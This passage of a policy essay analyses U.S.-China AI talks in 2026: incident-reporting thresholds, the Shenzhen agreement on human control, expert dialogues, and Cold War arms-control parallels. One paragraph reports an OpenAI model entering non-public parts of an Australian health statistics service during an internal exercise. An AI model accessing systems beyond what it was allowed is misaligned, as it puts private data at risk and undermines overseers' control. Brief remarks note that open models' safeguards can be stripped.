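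Neither government has publicly defined an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

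An example with invented numbers shows how a channel could make this mistake more likely. Suppose an AI agent on American servers breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to report nine in ten accidents through the channel, but no report arrives. Of every 100 such break-ins, 50 would be attacks and 5 would be unreported accidents, so the officials raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 91 per cent (50 in 55).

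Now suppose that American officials define a serious incident more narrowly and report only two accidents in ten. Then 40 of every 100 break-ins are unreported accidents, and when no report arrives, the chance of an attack is really 50 in 90, or 56 per cent. The Chinese officials have reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about what Washington reports. Without a channel, they would have kept their estimate at 50 per cent.

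Washington might also fail to warn a rival promptly about an AI accident because the company involved has not yet reported it to the government. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. The account comes from OpenAI, which reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

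The Shenzhen agreement has a similar problem. Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne). The first commitment would cover a ship's gun that automatically fires at an incoming missile, but the second probably would not, because few people would call this a major military action. The negotiators could find out whether they agree by asking whether each phrase covers that gun, much as the Americans tested the word "heavy" at SALT.

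### Unofficial dialogue and Chinese safety bodies

Unofficial contacts began before the official ones. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has worked with Brookings since October 2019, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded the centre. It is close to the government, as Arbatov's institute was, and its long partnership with Brookings resembles Doty's study group. In October 2026 Brookings hosted a discussion of practical ways to run the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

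The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons followed five years of this cooperation, but the timing alone does not show that the experts influenced it. Each government had its own good reasons to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons.

Computer scientists have met separately since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The group has the technical knowledge that Velikhov's committee had, but it is less clear that any member has Velikhov's access to political leaders.

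Chinese leaders sometimes listen to AI scientists. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work, and in April 2025 the Politburo invited Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, to lecture on AI. These events show respect for scientists, but do not establish that scientists help decide what China will say to the United States.

In February 2025, Chinese universities and research institutes launched a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association. It relies mainly on researchers at its member organisations, so the number of people it employs is a poor measure of Chinese expertise. China has no single institute with a large staff of government testers like the one in Britain. One of the association's members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation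 in Beijing.

Chinese researchers have less access to their foreign counterparts. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that China was left out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 to develop common testing methods.

### Companies and their own governments

Private companies hold much of the information an American negotiator would need. They run most of the tests on their own models and choose which results to publish. An official who has only a company's published account may know its conclusion but be unable to check the reasoning. Dobrynin was in a similar position when a general told him how many missiles of one type should count as equal to one of another type.

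The American government has more power over these companies than knowledge of their work. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that three days later the government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable but kept Mythos 5 for approved American users. Restricting a model three days after its release suggests officials had not fully assessed it beforehand.

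Chinese regulators may see more before a release, since companies need a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. But the assessments focus heavily on forbidden content, and a company can pass one without showing the government everything it is developing.

### The United States, China and everyone else

During the SALT talks, Moscow could read about American weapons in trade magazines, while Washington depended on satellites. With AI, the Americans are in some ways the more secretive side. MacCarthy and Schonander write that China's models are almost all "open source", so anyone can download and test them. Chinese institutions cannot examine Anthropic's Mythos in the same way. Anthropic shares it with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they can defend their systems, but none is Chinese, and the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's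 request for access.

An American tester who downloads a Chinese model can find out what it does, but not necessarily how its developers trained it or what they have not released. Former American officials therefore see talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Tong Zhao thought China wanted to learn about the United States in the same way.

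Most other countries have no AI company comparable to the leading American and Chinese ones, so they depend on the United States or China for models and often for advice about them. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). In November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" when a journalist asked about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

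Some of these governments may be closer to the developing countries that signed investment treaties than to the Soviet Union. They have reasons to trust a richer partner and few specialists who could find a trap in its proposals. This is a risk, but it has not yet been observed in these partnerships.

### Where the comparison fails

Soviet missile designers worked for the state, so Gorbachev could order the military to put a warhead on a cruiser for American scientists to measure. A president doesn't have such simple authority over an AI company's researchers, who can also leave for another employer. An arms control delegation that lacked information could in principle get it from another part of its own government, while an AI delegation may have to get it from a company with a commercial interest in the result.

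Chinese and American AI researchers also read many of the same papers. A Chinese diplomat who wants to understand how testers look for dangerous abilities in AI models can ask a colleague at a Beijing university instead of relying on an American. The gap in expertise is probably widest for unpublished results and unreleased models, and much narrower for general knowledge of how AI works.

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can copy and change it, and can often remove the developer's safeguards. The two governments could agree to limit future releases, but they could not recall copies already downloaded. An American proposal to restrict open models would also mainly affect China, whose companies depend on them to spread their technology. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back a competitor. Soviet officers made much the same complaint when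 the American idea of stability turned out to require cuts in Soviet heavy missiles.

Military AI is also hard to separate from civilian AI. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary of Lamberth and Scharre's article, compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine because AI has so many civilian uses. A satellite could count missile silos, but a photograph of a data centre does not show whether its computers are used to plan an attack or to run customer service.

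A negotiator who joined the talks knowing little about AI would also have to learn much faster than Semenov did. Semenov led the Soviet delegation for about nine years and learned much of the subject in that time, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos, released Fable and withdrew it within about ten weeks.

### Whether exchange is worth the risk

Expertise takes years to build, which is a reason for both sides to start now. Doty's group first met eight years before the ABM Treaty. A suspicious government may refuse a fair offer simply because nobody it trusts can check it. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that reveals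 nothing sensitive (EconoTimes).

Most of the evidence for this position comes from the Cold War. The evidence from AI consists of the Geneva talks, where the composition of the Chinese delegation is only one possible reason for the poor result, and a series of unofficial meetings whose effect on policy nobody has demonstrated. However, expert contact takes few resources, so even a small chance of preventing a misunderstanding could justify it.

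Others want to limit exchange because it might help a rival build better AI. Their argument is stronger for AI than it was for test detection. When an American seismologist explained how to identify an underground explosion, this did not help a Soviet colleague build a better bomb. But to find out whether a model can hack into a bank, testers have to draw out its best performance, and some of their methods could make the model more useful to an attacker. Mythos presents the same difficulty. MacCarthy and Schonander note that it helped defenders but also made new attacks possible.

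The size of the danger is much harder to judge. A company also has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, and researchers have already published a great deal about testing. The public record of the official talks does not show that either country gained an important ability from them. A country can try to stay ahead and still hold talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead but supports a separate dialogue limited to safety.

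Most of what happened in 2026 fits the view that state interests will decide the matter. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres (AsiaOne).

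In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). So far the two governments have agreed on things that require little of them, as one would expect if their specialists had no influence.

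But interests alone do not easily explain why the talks restarted when they did. The two countries were already rivals in AI before 2026, and both had reasons to fear accidents. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement about Mythos the turning point, because it showed that a model could find serious software weaknesses that people had missed. If they are right, new technical information changed what the governments thought was in their interest. That information came from a company's announcement, though, not from a meeting between American and Chinese scientists.
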